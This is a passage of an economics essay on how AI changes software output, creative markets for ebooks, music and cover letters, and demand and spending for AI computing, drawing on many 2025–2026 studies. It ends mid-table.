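*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the internal records of a company that sells an online customer-support service to other businesses. The company wanted to turn faster coding into more finished work. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for AI tools without a spending limit.

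The records cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, they attributed a rise of about 1.5 times to the tools. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so they could not tell how much was due to AI. Some other statistical methods gave smaller effects.

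The extra pull requests seem to be substantive. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. By the study's estimates for April 2026, developers submitted 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, including 2.1 times as many new features and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. The increase in bug fixes could mean that the company was clearing up old faults or that AI was adding new ones.

Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI and kept growing with use. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. In the company studied by He and colleagues, AI users showed no clear extra gain after new models came out. But Demirer and colleagues, using GitHub data, found that the output of early Claude Code adopters rose sharply once a better model arrived in November 2025. The GitHub result is probably the better guide, because by then the company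 had very few people working without AI to serve as a comparison.

Reviewing became a bottleneck, as Demirer and colleagues' model would predict. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company responded mainly by using AI to review them. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Many of the remaining human reviewers approved changes without commenting.

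Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. These results are reassuring, but the measures are very rough. He and colleagues point out that they miss many defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain.

### Better software, bottlenecks or unused output

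The missing productivity gains could be in better software, in work waiting for people to act on it, or in programs that hardly anyone uses, and each explanation leads to a different prediction.

| | Better software | Bottlenecks | Unused output | Measured so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | Fewer for the same amount of use | Similar, or more if firms skip review | Many, but few people meet them | Rough proxies only |
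| Features | More per release, and people use them | A growing backlog | More released, few used | Number, but not use |
| Security | Fewer flaws and faster repairs | Similar, or worse if firms skip review | More abandoned programs with flaws | Not in these studies |
| Price | Steady, but lower after adjusting for quality | Little change | Little change for established products | Only up to 2024 |
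| Staffing | Steady or rising | Fewer coders, more reviewers and testers | Little change at established firms | Indirectly, at one company |

The evidence on defects does not suggest that most of the gain went into reliability. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) describes an earlier study, led by He, of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. In that study, the projects sped up only temporarily, while warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30 per cent and code complexity rose by 41 per cent, and both increases lasted.

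Developers are more positive. In the *Evolving with AI* (2026) survey, 48 per cent said AI had improved the quality of their code and 10 per cent said AI had made it worse. The choice of tool may matter a great deal. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged code from a sample of 37,623 pull requests for 90 days. On several measures, quality differed more between five AI agents than between agents and humans.

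The doubling in feature pull requests is the best evidence that software got better. A company that sells an online service can give customers a new feature without publishing a numbered release, so this measure is closer to finished output than anything in the GitHub data. But He and colleagues did not measure whether customers used the new features or would have paid more for them.

Price data cannot yet show whether a quality race is absorbing the productivity gains from AI coding tools. Packaged software became about 2 per cent more expensive between 2022 and 2024, while AI autocomplete was spreading, and the official series stops before coding agents arrived. A bottleneck and a quality race would both leave prices roughly unchanged, so statisticians would need a good quality adjustment to tell them apart.

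The company's staffing fits a quality race better than cost-cutting. If total pull requests grew 3.1-fold and pull requests per active developer grew 2.09-fold, the number of people submitting code must have risen by roughly half. Monthly spending on Claude Code per active developer rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, when it came to about $19 per pull request. The company almost certainly spent more on development than before. But it may simply have been growing, and its target was to produce more, so other firms could choose differently.

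Bottlenecks probably explain much of the gap in open-source projects, where volunteers often review the code and no manager can assign more people to it. Unused output is the most likely explanation for the surge in new apps. At the company, much of the gain seems to have gone into features and fixes because automated review let it avoid the bottleneck, though with a loss of quality that may not be visible for years.

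Even there, nobody has shown that a race was the cause. Ellickson's test for supermarkets would also work for software. Researchers would test whether companies add features faster when their rivals do, while their own customers and costs stay the same. Pull-request records are detailed enough for this, but several competing companies would have to share them, and the one that gave He and colleagues access did so on condition of anonymity.

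## AI-written books, music and applications since 2022

Monthly releases of new ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. AI had made the first copy of a book very cheap to produce, and many people used it to publish more books without making them better. Job applications also became much easier to write, but better letters don't increase the number of jobs. In both cases, competition uses up much of the saving, as it does in a quality race, but buyers and employers don't necessarily get anything better.

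### Three times as many books

In *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), Reimers and Waldfogel found that the average new ebook got fewer readers and worse star ratings as releases grew, while the number of modestly used books rose. This is the latest of several versions of the paper. The method and figures below come from the May 2026 revision, titled *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*.

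Amazon doesn't publish sales figures for each ebook, so the researchers counted reader ratings for a random sample of 331,360 books released between 2020 and 2025. In a separate sample, the number of ratings closely tracked sales. Because older books have had longer to collect ratings, the researchers counted twice, in February and April 2026, and used the growth between the two dates to estimate how many ratings each book would have six years after release. "Quality" here means whatever makes people choose a book, so a badly written bestseller scores higher than a well-written novel that hardly anyone buys.

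The researchers also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of the books through AI-detection software. The share containing AI text was close to zero until the end of 2022, then rose to 30 per cent in 2023, 45 per cent in 2024 and over 60 per cent during 2025. AI books received 61 per cent fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month.

Much of that gap comes from who uses AI. Authors who first published after 2022 used it in more than 40 per cent of their books, while established authors used it in about 10 per cent. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap shrank to between 35 and 40 per cent of its original size. The gap has also narrowed over time. In the eight smaller categories where they followed authors' careers, AI books received 89 per cent fewer ratings than other books in 2023 and 78 per cent fewer in 2025.

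The average quality of new books can fall while readers get more good ones. If the number of new books triples, the 500th best is likely to be better than before, even if most of the additions are poor. Books at a given rank did improve in most of the market, but not among the 200 most popular new books in each category each month.

Ratings for human-written books stayed about the same throughout. That doesn't rule out a quality race, because readers might divide their attention as before if all authors improved their books equally. But authors who had published before language models arrived released more books after 2023, and they would probably have released fewer if each book had taken more work.

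### What the extra books were worth to readers

Reimers and Waldfogel estimated the gain in consumer surplus, the benefit readers get from books beyond what they pay. For each year, they compared the value of all new books with the value of the human-written ones alone. Their model infers a book's appeal from its share of total use. A number between zero and one, *σ*, measures how readily readers swap one book for another. As long as new books are a small part of what people could choose to do, the calculation reduces to approximately

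gain = (1 / *h*)^(1 − *σ*) − 1,

where *h* is the human-written books' share of all use. With *σ* at 0.443, AI books raised the surplus by 0.44 per cent in 2023, 3.26 per cent in 2024 and 7.23 per cent in 2025. The last figure implies that *h* was about 0.88. More than half of that year's new books contained AI text, but they received only about 12 per cent of the use.

The gain for 2025 would be 9.8 per cent if *σ* were 0.25 and 3.2 per cent if it were 0.75, since an extra book adds less when readers already have close substitutes. The method can't produce a loss estimate because it counts every extra book as at least slightly useful, ignores time wasted on bad ones, and assumes that the human-written books would have been the same without AI.

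Estimates of how much AI books add to surplus have changed greatly. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel put the possible gain at a quarter to a half. They compared a world where all books were produced as in 2020–22 with one where all were produced as in 2023–25, which attributed the entire increase in releases to AI. NBER's summary *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (May 2026) puts the gain at 5 per cent for the actual increase in releases and 10 per cent for a tripling. The latest abstract gives no percentage and says that AI books raised the surplus "only modestly". Given these changes, the evidence does not support a much more precise estimate.

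### Lower earnings per book

Writers who don't use AI may still lose readers to those who do. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues ran AI detection on the full text of 14,419 novels, nearly all self-published, and matched them with daily Amazon sales. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20 per cent of titles and 12 per cent of sales overall. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by mid-2026, when they also made up 31 per cent of new entrants to the sample's top 25 lists.

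Some writers rely on volume. An author known as Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 names in one year and sold roughly 50,000 copies, or about 250 per book.

Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold and revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per title fell by more than half. This comparison exaggerates the decline because the sample contains only books published since January 2023. The first quarter includes only new releases, while the last also includes three years of older books, which usually sell less.

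Revenue around a book's launch is a fairer measure. Between 2023 and 2025, it fell in six of eight genres. For books with no AI text, it fell in seven. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared last and was least common, and where these books earned 35 per cent more. This is consistent with AI books taking sales from the others, though Chakrabarty and colleagues can't rule out other causes. Established authors can publish more, as Reimers and Waldfogel found, and still earn less per book.

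Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* that illustrations on the art site Pixiv received fewer bookmarks after an AI image generator launched. Artists who drew subjects that attracted many AI pictures, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads the most.

### Half the uploads and few of the listeners

The French music service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If that is still true, genuine listening to AI tracks is less than half a per cent of all streams.

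Uploads of AI-generated music have grown much faster than listening to it. In April 2026, Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) put uploads at 75,000 AI tracks a day and their share of streams at 1 to 3 per cent.

The low listening figures are weak evidence that people dislike the music. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists, so few listeners come across them by accident. In a survey it commissioned, 97 per cent of respondents couldn't tell AI songs from a human-made one in a blind test. Deezer also sells its detection technology, which gives it a reason to stress the problem.

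The fraud depends on services paying artists according to their share of total streams, which Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains is how Spotify, Apple Music and several others pay. If bots produced 3 per cent of the streams a service paid for, everyone else would receive 3 per cent less. Deezer tries to prevent this by withholding payment for fraudulent streams. Someone who uploads thousands of tracks for bots to play has no reason to make them good.

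### Cover letters that tell employers less

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs worth $30 to $250, submitted before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used a language model to score how well each proposal addressed the job, and gave no credit for tailoring if the worker had sent nearly the same text elsewhere.

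| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer considered | 12 | 17 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Average tailoring score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value of a better-tailored proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Jobs that led to a hire (before = 100) | 100 | 97 |

The later figures for time, tailoring and value cover jobs posted after late March 2024. "Better-tailored" means one standard deviation higher, and the value is the price cut that would have improved a worker's chances by the same amount.

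Before ChatGPT, employers could learn something about a worker from even a minute or two of writing. Workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them more closely to the job and, if hired, were more likely to finish with a five-star rating. In April 2023 Freelancer.com launched a tool that writes a proposal in one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average for tailoring, but the workers who spent longest on them had lower scores. Across all applications, tailoring no longer predicted who would do the job well. The time a worker had spent still did, but employers couldn't see it.

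Workers spent less time on each application but more in total. Multiplying the averages gives about 43 minutes of applicants' time per job before ChatGPT and 68 minutes after. AI may not be responsible for the whole increase, because 46 per cent more workers applied in the later period and some may have come for other reasons. But employers made almost the same number of hires per job, so the extra time mostly went into competing for the same work.

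Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without written proposals to estimate who lost. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tended to need slightly higher pay, so they struggled to compete on price alone. Wages fell by 5 per cent, and employers were about as well off as before because lower pay made up for weaker hires.

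This simulates a complete loss of information, whereas real employers still gave proposals some weight. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same site in the five months after the tool's launch. The link between a tailored letter and an employer's reply fell by 52 per cent. Employers relied more on workers' past record on the site, which may favour established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages.

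They also found some evidence that access to the tool raised a worker's chance of a reply by about 5 per cent. An individual can therefore gain from using AI even if applicants as a group do not.

### More strong papers for the same doctoral places

Wang models a slower and more expensive contest, in which research assistants compete for doctoral places. The model is theoretical and uses no data on admissions since generative AI arrived. In it, a professor promises an assistant a good recommendation letter in return for accepting a low wage.

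Suppose 100 assistants compete for 20 places, and the committees choose only among the 30 who have helped produce a strong paper, so each of those 30 has a 67 per cent chance of a place. If AI raises the number with a strong paper to 60, the chance falls to 33 per cent. The standard of the papers has risen, but the same number of people get in. As in the contest among film studios, making the work easier doesn't increase the total reward.

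Wang also expects recommendation letters to become less reliable, because an assistant can use AI to hand in polished routine work without much thought. Wang calls this "effort laundering". Professors who care about their reputation would then give more weight to original ideas and to work they had watched the assistant do. The Freelancer.com studies support part of this argument, since employers there also turned to evidence that was harder to fake. But other researchers can still use a good paper if its author doesn't get a place, whereas a cover letter is useless once the employer has chosen someone.

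### When better tools reduce effort

Easier tools can also lead people to put less work into quality. For *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (2025), Chen, Gong and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong and ShanghaiTech University recruited 219 professional and student illustrators. Each made two illustrations of scenes from novels, with up to 150 minutes per picture. For the second picture, 168 could use an AI image generator. Experts scored the pictures without knowing who had used AI, and the best pictures won prizes of up to 10,000 yuan.

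Illustrators using AI took 15 minutes to reach a standard that had taken them 60 minutes without it. Working beyond about an hour brought almost no improvement. Of those who used AI, 77 per cent spent less time than on their first picture, and 36 per cent produced a worse one. Average quality rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The washing machine had a different effect from the image generator because it made every hour of laundry more productive, while the image generator mostly gave artists a head start. Suppose, as in the housework example, that each doubling of time adds the same amount to quality. A tool that doubles the speed of all the work doesn't change how long it is worth working, so the whole gain goes into quality. With a 45-minute head start, an artist who used to stop after 120 minutes reaches the same point after 75. Another minute of work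 then adds as much quality as it used to after 120 minutes, so she stops there, with a picture no better than before.

The illustrators fell between these two cases. Access to AI shortened their work by 24 minutes on average, about half the head start, and many of them still improved their pictures.

The participants left this time unused even though they were competing for prizes, so rivalry alone doesn't guarantee a quality race. Extra effort also has to make a noticeable difference. But they were working on a single picture with a 2024 tool and could choose when to stop. A film director might have made them use all 150 minutes, and the second hour might make more difference with a better tool.

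### Where standards rose

The main change in ebooks and music was higher output. The clearest improvement for customers was in the middle of the ebook market, below each category's top 200. Cover letters also improved, but employers learned less about applicants from them, and Wang's model predicts a similar effect for research papers. The illustrators took most of their productivity gain as free time.

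There was probably no quality race in ebooks because outspending rivals on a single title doesn't bring in enough readers. Listing a book costs almost nothing, nobody knows in advance which ones will sell, and a short preview shows little of the work that went into the rest. Ten quickly made books can therefore be a better bet than one that took ten times the work. A film studio or large game publisher can show off an expensive production in a trailer, so it has more reason to put its savings into one title.

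## Demand for AI computing as its price falls, 2023–2026

A company that builds software on a language model pays by the token, a fragment of text about three quarters of a word long. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. But the average price that buyers paid per token barely changed during 2025, because they kept switching to better models, and total spending rose steeply.

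The computing needed for inference, which means running trained models rather than training them, is the product of four terms:

computing = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × computation per token.

More efficient models lower the last term. Total computing falls only if the other three together grow by less than that saving.

### Evidence on each term

Estimates of how many firms use AI differ widely. In a US Census Bureau survey described in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18 per cent of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, with the share expected to reach 22 per cent within six months. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives in which 78 per cent of firms already used it. Larger firms use AI more, but weighting the census figure by employment raises it to only 32 per cent, so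 firm size doesn't explain the whole gap. The number of firms using AI could still grow more than fivefold if the census figure is right, but by only 28 per cent if the executive survey is right.

The number of tasks per user can also grow, since 57 per cent of adopters in the census survey use AI in three or fewer business functions, but it is probably not the fastest-growing component of demand. At the customer-support company that He and colleagues studied, spending per developer on Claude Code rose twentyfold in nine months, far faster than output. Most of that increase must have come from developers adopting the tool and using more tokens per task.

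An AI agent processes more text than a chatbot answering a single question, because it reads files, makes changes, runs tests and rereads much of the earlier text before each step. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, say that long, multi-step agent work has grown rapidly since November 2025 and now dominates the traffic. Token counts overstate the computing this work requires, because a provider can store and reuse the results of processing text the model has already read, and charge much less for that text. In SemiAnalysis's benchmark of agent work, stored results were available more than 95 per cent of the time.

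Computation per token has fallen in some ways and risen in others. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Du calculates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) that this cuts computation per token 18-fold. Longer requests increase it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the world's AI chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second in late 2025, depending on how much text each request contained.

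A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* allows a rough check on the whole equation. The capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so the computing needed for a given amount of agent work fell by about 43 per cent. If the chips were equally busy throughout, the product of the first three terms grew 4.6-fold. The census figures imply that the number of firms using AI was growing about 1.5-fold a year, which would leave a threefold rise in work per firm. This is only a rough guide to the proportions, because consumers and firms in other countries use the same chips.

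### Cheaper tokens at the same cost per task

Because a benchmark's questions are fixed, it is useful for comparing the cost of an unchanged task with what people actually spend on it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined token prices with records of how many tokens each model used on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. Between 2024 and 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. But the cost of running the tests on then-current models stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and wrote much more reasoning before answering.

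This is much like Blinn's law in film rendering. But people who run benchmarks want to know how well a model can do, while paying customers also care about the cost. The software-engineering estimate is also based on only 19 models, and its margin of error includes the possibility that costs did not fall.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect for paying customers. Suppose each attempt by a model has an independent 40 per cent chance of fixing a software fault, an automatic test reliably identifies a working fix, and the buyer spends $1 per fault.

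| Price of an attempt | Attempts for $1 | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 1 | 40% |
| $0.50 | 2 | 64% |
| $0.20 | 5 | 92% |
| $0.10 | 10 | 99% |

A buyer has good reason to spend the savings from the first fivefold price cut on more attempts. The final halving of the price adds only about seven percentage points, so the buyer will probably then keep the savings or give the model harder faults. Agents can therefore hold the cost of a task steady for a while as prices fall, but more attempts eventually stop improving results on any one kind of task.

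### What buyers paid per token

Demirer and colleagues (Demirer also co-wrote the GitHub study of coding tools) collected prices and usage from archived pages of the OpenRouter marketplace and from records of Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They measured models' capability with an index of eight benchmarks. During 2025 the average price per million tokens stayed near $1 for text sent to models and moved between about $2 and $4 for text they produced. The median capability score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

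In the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version, which asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the researchers conclude that firms used the price declines "to purchase better, not just cheaper, AI".

Not every buyer wanted the best model. In December 2025 about nine tenths of tokens went to models scoring 0.6 or less, although the best scored above 0.7. Programmers used models with an average score of 0.51, and translators' software used models averaging 0.32. Buyers paid $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine marketing and 17 cents for translation. A translation company may be happy with last year's quality at a much lower price and so have little reason to join a quality race.

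Zhang and colleagues studied OpenRouter over the period from February 2024 to October 2026. They found that the price of a model of fixed quality fell by 71 per cent a year, while the average price paid fell by 17 per cent. By the method used earlier for cars, buyers received about 15 per cent of the gain as cheaper tokens and 85 per cent as better models. For cars before 1940, 40 per cent of the gain went into quality. The comparison isn't exact, because a driver buys a whole car, while a software company can change how many tokens it uses.

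Makers rarely cut the prices of existing models on OpenRouter, and buyers moved to newer ones. Du similarly found almost no steady price decline among flagship models, while the price of cheap models halved about every 13 months. Part of this result follows from Du's definition, which counts only models costing more than $5 per million input tokens as flagships. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* describes the same pattern in August 2026, with prices falling for low- and middle-tier models and holding up better for the most capable.

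In 2026, American businesses began to take more of the gain from improvements in AI as lower prices. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The average price Ramp's customers paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents by September, partly because AI companies cut prices and partly because customers chose simpler models. The most capable models' share of use fell from 53 to 45 per cent in about a month.

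### An elasticity just above one

Anyone with enough chips can run an open model because its maker has published it, so several companies sell the same model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues used these price differences to estimate how strongly demand responds to price, with 32,539 daily observations of what each company charged and how many tokens it sold.

A simple comparison gave a price elasticity of demand of 0.55, but better models cost more, so this estimate mixed the effects of price and quality. Comparing hosts of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. Adjusting for each host's usual popularity and for daily changes in demand for each model gave 1.11.

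With an elasticity of 1.1, a tenfold price cut multiplies the number of tokens by 10^1.1, or 12.6. Spending changes by a factor of

12.6 / 10 = 1.26,

so it rises by 26 per cent. If the price fell only because each token needed a tenth of the computation, total computing would also rise by 26 per cent, a small Jevons effect.

The estimate is too imprecise to establish even that. Its standard error is 0.22, giving a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Within that range, a tenfold price cut could do anything from halving spending to raising it 3.5-fold.

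The elasticity for the whole market is also likely to be lower. When one host cuts its price, much of its new business comes from other hosts, and OpenRouter automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. If the market elasticity were 0.8, a tenfold price cut would reduce spending by 37 per cent. Demirer and colleagues therefore saw "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects" in the short run.

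They called their estimates preliminary. The journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only the OpenRouter data, and its abstract doesn't include an elasticity or refer to the Jevons paradox. Zhang and colleagues compared different models instead of different hosts and estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 for the typical model. That is probably too low, because expensive models may have advantages that aren't recorded in the data, and because a seller facing an elasticity below one could earn more by raising its price.

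### How much growth the price can explain

If the price of a model of a given standard falls by 71 per cent a year and the elasticity is 1.1, spending should grow by about 13 per cent a year. The table compares this with annual growth rates given by Zhang and colleagues. The last column shows how high the elasticity would have to be for falling prices to explain all of the growth.

| | Growth in a year | Growth left to explain | Elasticity needed |
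|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | 3.0-fold | 2.7-fold | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's revenue | 4.5-fold | 4.0-fold | 2.2 |
| Paid use of OpenRouter | 10- to 30-fold | 9- to 26-fold | 2.9 to 3.7 |

Falling prices explain 4 to 11 per cent of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest must have come from better models, new uses and new users. OpenRouter was also winning customers from other sellers, so the first two rows are a better guide to the market.

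The effects of better models and new uses are difficult to separate. Demirer and colleagues found that total use on OpenRouter rarely jumped above its trend after major model releases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the most capable models, mainly replaced use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models that seemed to bring in new demand were fast and cheap, such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. This points towards new uses, although many small improvements in quality could have a large combined effect without any single release standing out.

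### Why the long run may be different

A price cut that lasts for years can make new kinds of work worthwhile. A developer may switch hosts to save 5 per cent today, but won't redesign a product for that. If an AI check of an invoice costs 50 cents and prevents errors worth 10 cents on average, no firm will use it. At 5 cents, every firm with invoices has a reason to. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as work crossing a "participation threshold". A comparison of hosts over a few months would miss most of the demand from these new uses.

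The price elasticities of the first three terms in the computing equation are also added together. Suppose a 1 per cent fall in the price of tokens eventually raises the number of users by 0.3 per cent, tasks per user by 0.5 per cent and tokens per task by 0.6 per cent. Each elasticity is below one, but the total is 1.4, so a tenfold price cut raises spending 2.5-fold.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), the first version of the OpenRouter study, focused on tokens per task. In its model, cheaper tokens lead developers to build agents that reason for longer, remember more text and use more tools, so one request can trigger hundreds of steps. Zhang and Zhang called the result a "structural Jevons paradox", in which total computing and spending both rise.

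The mechanism is plausible, and the growth of agents since November 2025 fits it. But in the paper's model, spending rises only if agent designs respond strongly enough to price, and that response still needs to be measured. The paper's simulation doesn't test it, because it runs on the same assumptions. The later version with sales data measured how buyers choose between AI models rather than how agent designs respond to price.

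After DeepSeek's efficient models appeared in early 2025, Epoch AI argued in an essay that better algorithms would raise spending on computing. It gave two reasons. First, a better training method makes a very large training run more rewarding, because the same amount of computing produces a more capable model. Second, when AI can do people's work, firms shift money from wages to AI as AI gets cheaper.

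The second reason depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace other inputs with AI. While AI is a small part of a firm's costs, this elasticity is nearly equal to the price elasticity of demand. Demirer and colleagues therefore disagree with Epoch AI about whether the same quantity is above one, but the two groups consider very different periods, and Demirer and colleagues explicitly allow for a Jevons effect in the long run.

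Epoch AI's main evidence is that spending on AI computing rose more than a thousandfold during a decade when algorithms kept improving. This shows that efficiency doesn't always lower spending, but spending might have risen for other reasons, despite the savings. The essay also gives a good counterexample. The price of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, and American spending on computers grew to about 1 per cent of GDP by 2000. The share then fell, although computation kept getting cheaper, because most people had the computers they wanted, just as they had earlier come to own all the cotton clothes they wanted.

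Epoch AI expects AI to escape this limit if it can replace workers broadly. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and all computing hardware made up about 0.6 per cent when the essay appeared, so spending on hardware could rise as much as a hundredfold. If AI remains mainly a better chatbot, demand could level off as it did for computers. Agents have since spread, which makes the first outcome more likely than it looked in early 2025, but firms' recent moves to cheaper models show that demand for quality still has limits.

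### Training as a race among laboratories

Computing used to serve customers is a marginal cost, so ordinary pricing theory predicts that savings on it will lower prices, and they have. Training a model and running the experiments behind it are first-copy costs. For these, Sutton's theory predicts that when quality becomes cheaper, firms will buy more of it rather than cut their budgets. Epoch AI's first argument amounts to the same prediction.

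AI laboratories have also increased their use of computing. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, even as better algorithms reduced the amount needed for a given result. Epoch AI also found that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went into experiments rather than serving customers or final training runs. OpenAI's total computing power then grew about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025 (Epoch AI).

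Buyers will pay much more for a better model. Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that a model one standard deviation more capable than another could charge about 50 times as much and keep the same share of use. That figure is surely too high, because their method probably understates how much buyers care about price, but even a fraction of that premium would justify a lot of spending on training.

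A leading model's advantage doesn't last. Over its life, a leading model on OpenRouter faced between 48 and 74 rival releases of similar or greater capability, more than one every two weeks. Zhang and colleagues calculate that at least three quarters of the money spent on new versions in a year replaces capability that competitors have made obsolete. The proportion is lower for development as a whole, because a laboratory reuses its data, methods and infrastructure in its next models. If half of its development spending goes into these reusable assets, about three fifths of the total goes on replacement.

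The evidence from Anthropic's accounts is less clear. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending was growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Revenue was therefore growing faster than computing costs, whereas at the silent-film studio Fox, budgets had grown faster than film rentals. Anthropic's growing market is enough to explain its higher spending so far.

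Anthropic's spending plans are harder to explain without rivalry. Fortune reports that the company's November securities filing disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That would last 22 years at the third quarter's rate of about $40 billion a year, about four years if spending doubles each year, and about two and a half if it keeps growing fourfold a year. A company with no competitors might also reserve computing for a market it expected to grow, but it could wait to see whether that growth came, whereas a laboratory with rivals may lose the chips to them if it waits.

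### What could end the race

Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones of similar measured capability. Open models limit how long a laboratory can charge a high price for any level of quality. So far they have taken less business than the price gap would suggest. They accounted for about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, and Roytburg reports that only 3.6 per cent of the businesses on Ramp's platform use open or Chinese models.

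The laboratories' own cheaper models may be a bigger threat to their best ones. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, says companies are setting defaults that steer staff away from the most capable models because mid-tier models are now very good. The 1 per cent of firms that spend most, which provide about 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent in August 2026. One month is too short to establish a trend, but if the cuts continued, a better model would bring in less extra revenue, and outspending rivals on training would stop being profitable.

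Lenders could also stop the race before customers do. Roytburg puts investment in AI computing at roughly 2 per cent of GDP a year, twice the share that computers reached in 2000, although the two figures may not cover the same things. Morgan Stanley has warned that if token prices fall, up to $300 billion of bonds could be vulnerable, issued by companies that built data centres before signing tenants. A laboratory with long-term commitments can't easily cut its costs when revenue disappoints, so it would have to raise more money just when investors had become more cautious.

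The supply of chips and electricity limits how fast AI computing can grow. By January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice as much as New York City uses, according to The Decoder. Total chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, which judged in its essay that computing for training could keep growing at its past rate until at least 2030 if investors paid for it. A shortage would slow the growth of computing but not necessarily of spending, because laboratories would bid against each other for the same chips, as film studios once did for Chaplin. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing.

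## What quality races change in forecasts of growth, prices and jobs

Most forecasts of AI's effect on the economy start from how much it lowers the cost of each task, and pay less attention to what firms do with the savings. Yet how firms use the savings can determine whether the effects of the same technology appear in official statistics as growth, as lower inflation or not at all.

An imaginary economy makes $1 trillion of goods and services a year. Its only cost is the wages of its 10 million workers, who each earn $100,000. One sector makes a tenth of the total, with sales of $100 billion and 1 million workers. AI then halves the cost of every task in that sector, so work that used to take $100 of labour now takes $45 of labour and $5 of computing.

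If the sector sells the same products at half the price, buyers have $50 billion left to spend on other things. The sector now needs 450,000 workers and its computing suppliers need 50,000. The remaining 500,000 can make those other things, so total output rises by 5 per cent. If owners keep the saving and spend it instead, output rises by the same amount but prices don't fall.

In a quality race, firms keep spending $100 billion, which now pays for twice as much work. Suppose buyers value the result 50 per cent more than the old product. In a contest where rivals' efforts cancel out, firms do the same extra work, but buyers end up no better off.

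| Where the saving goes | Measured output of the economy | Price index | Jobs in the sector | Sector's spending on computing |
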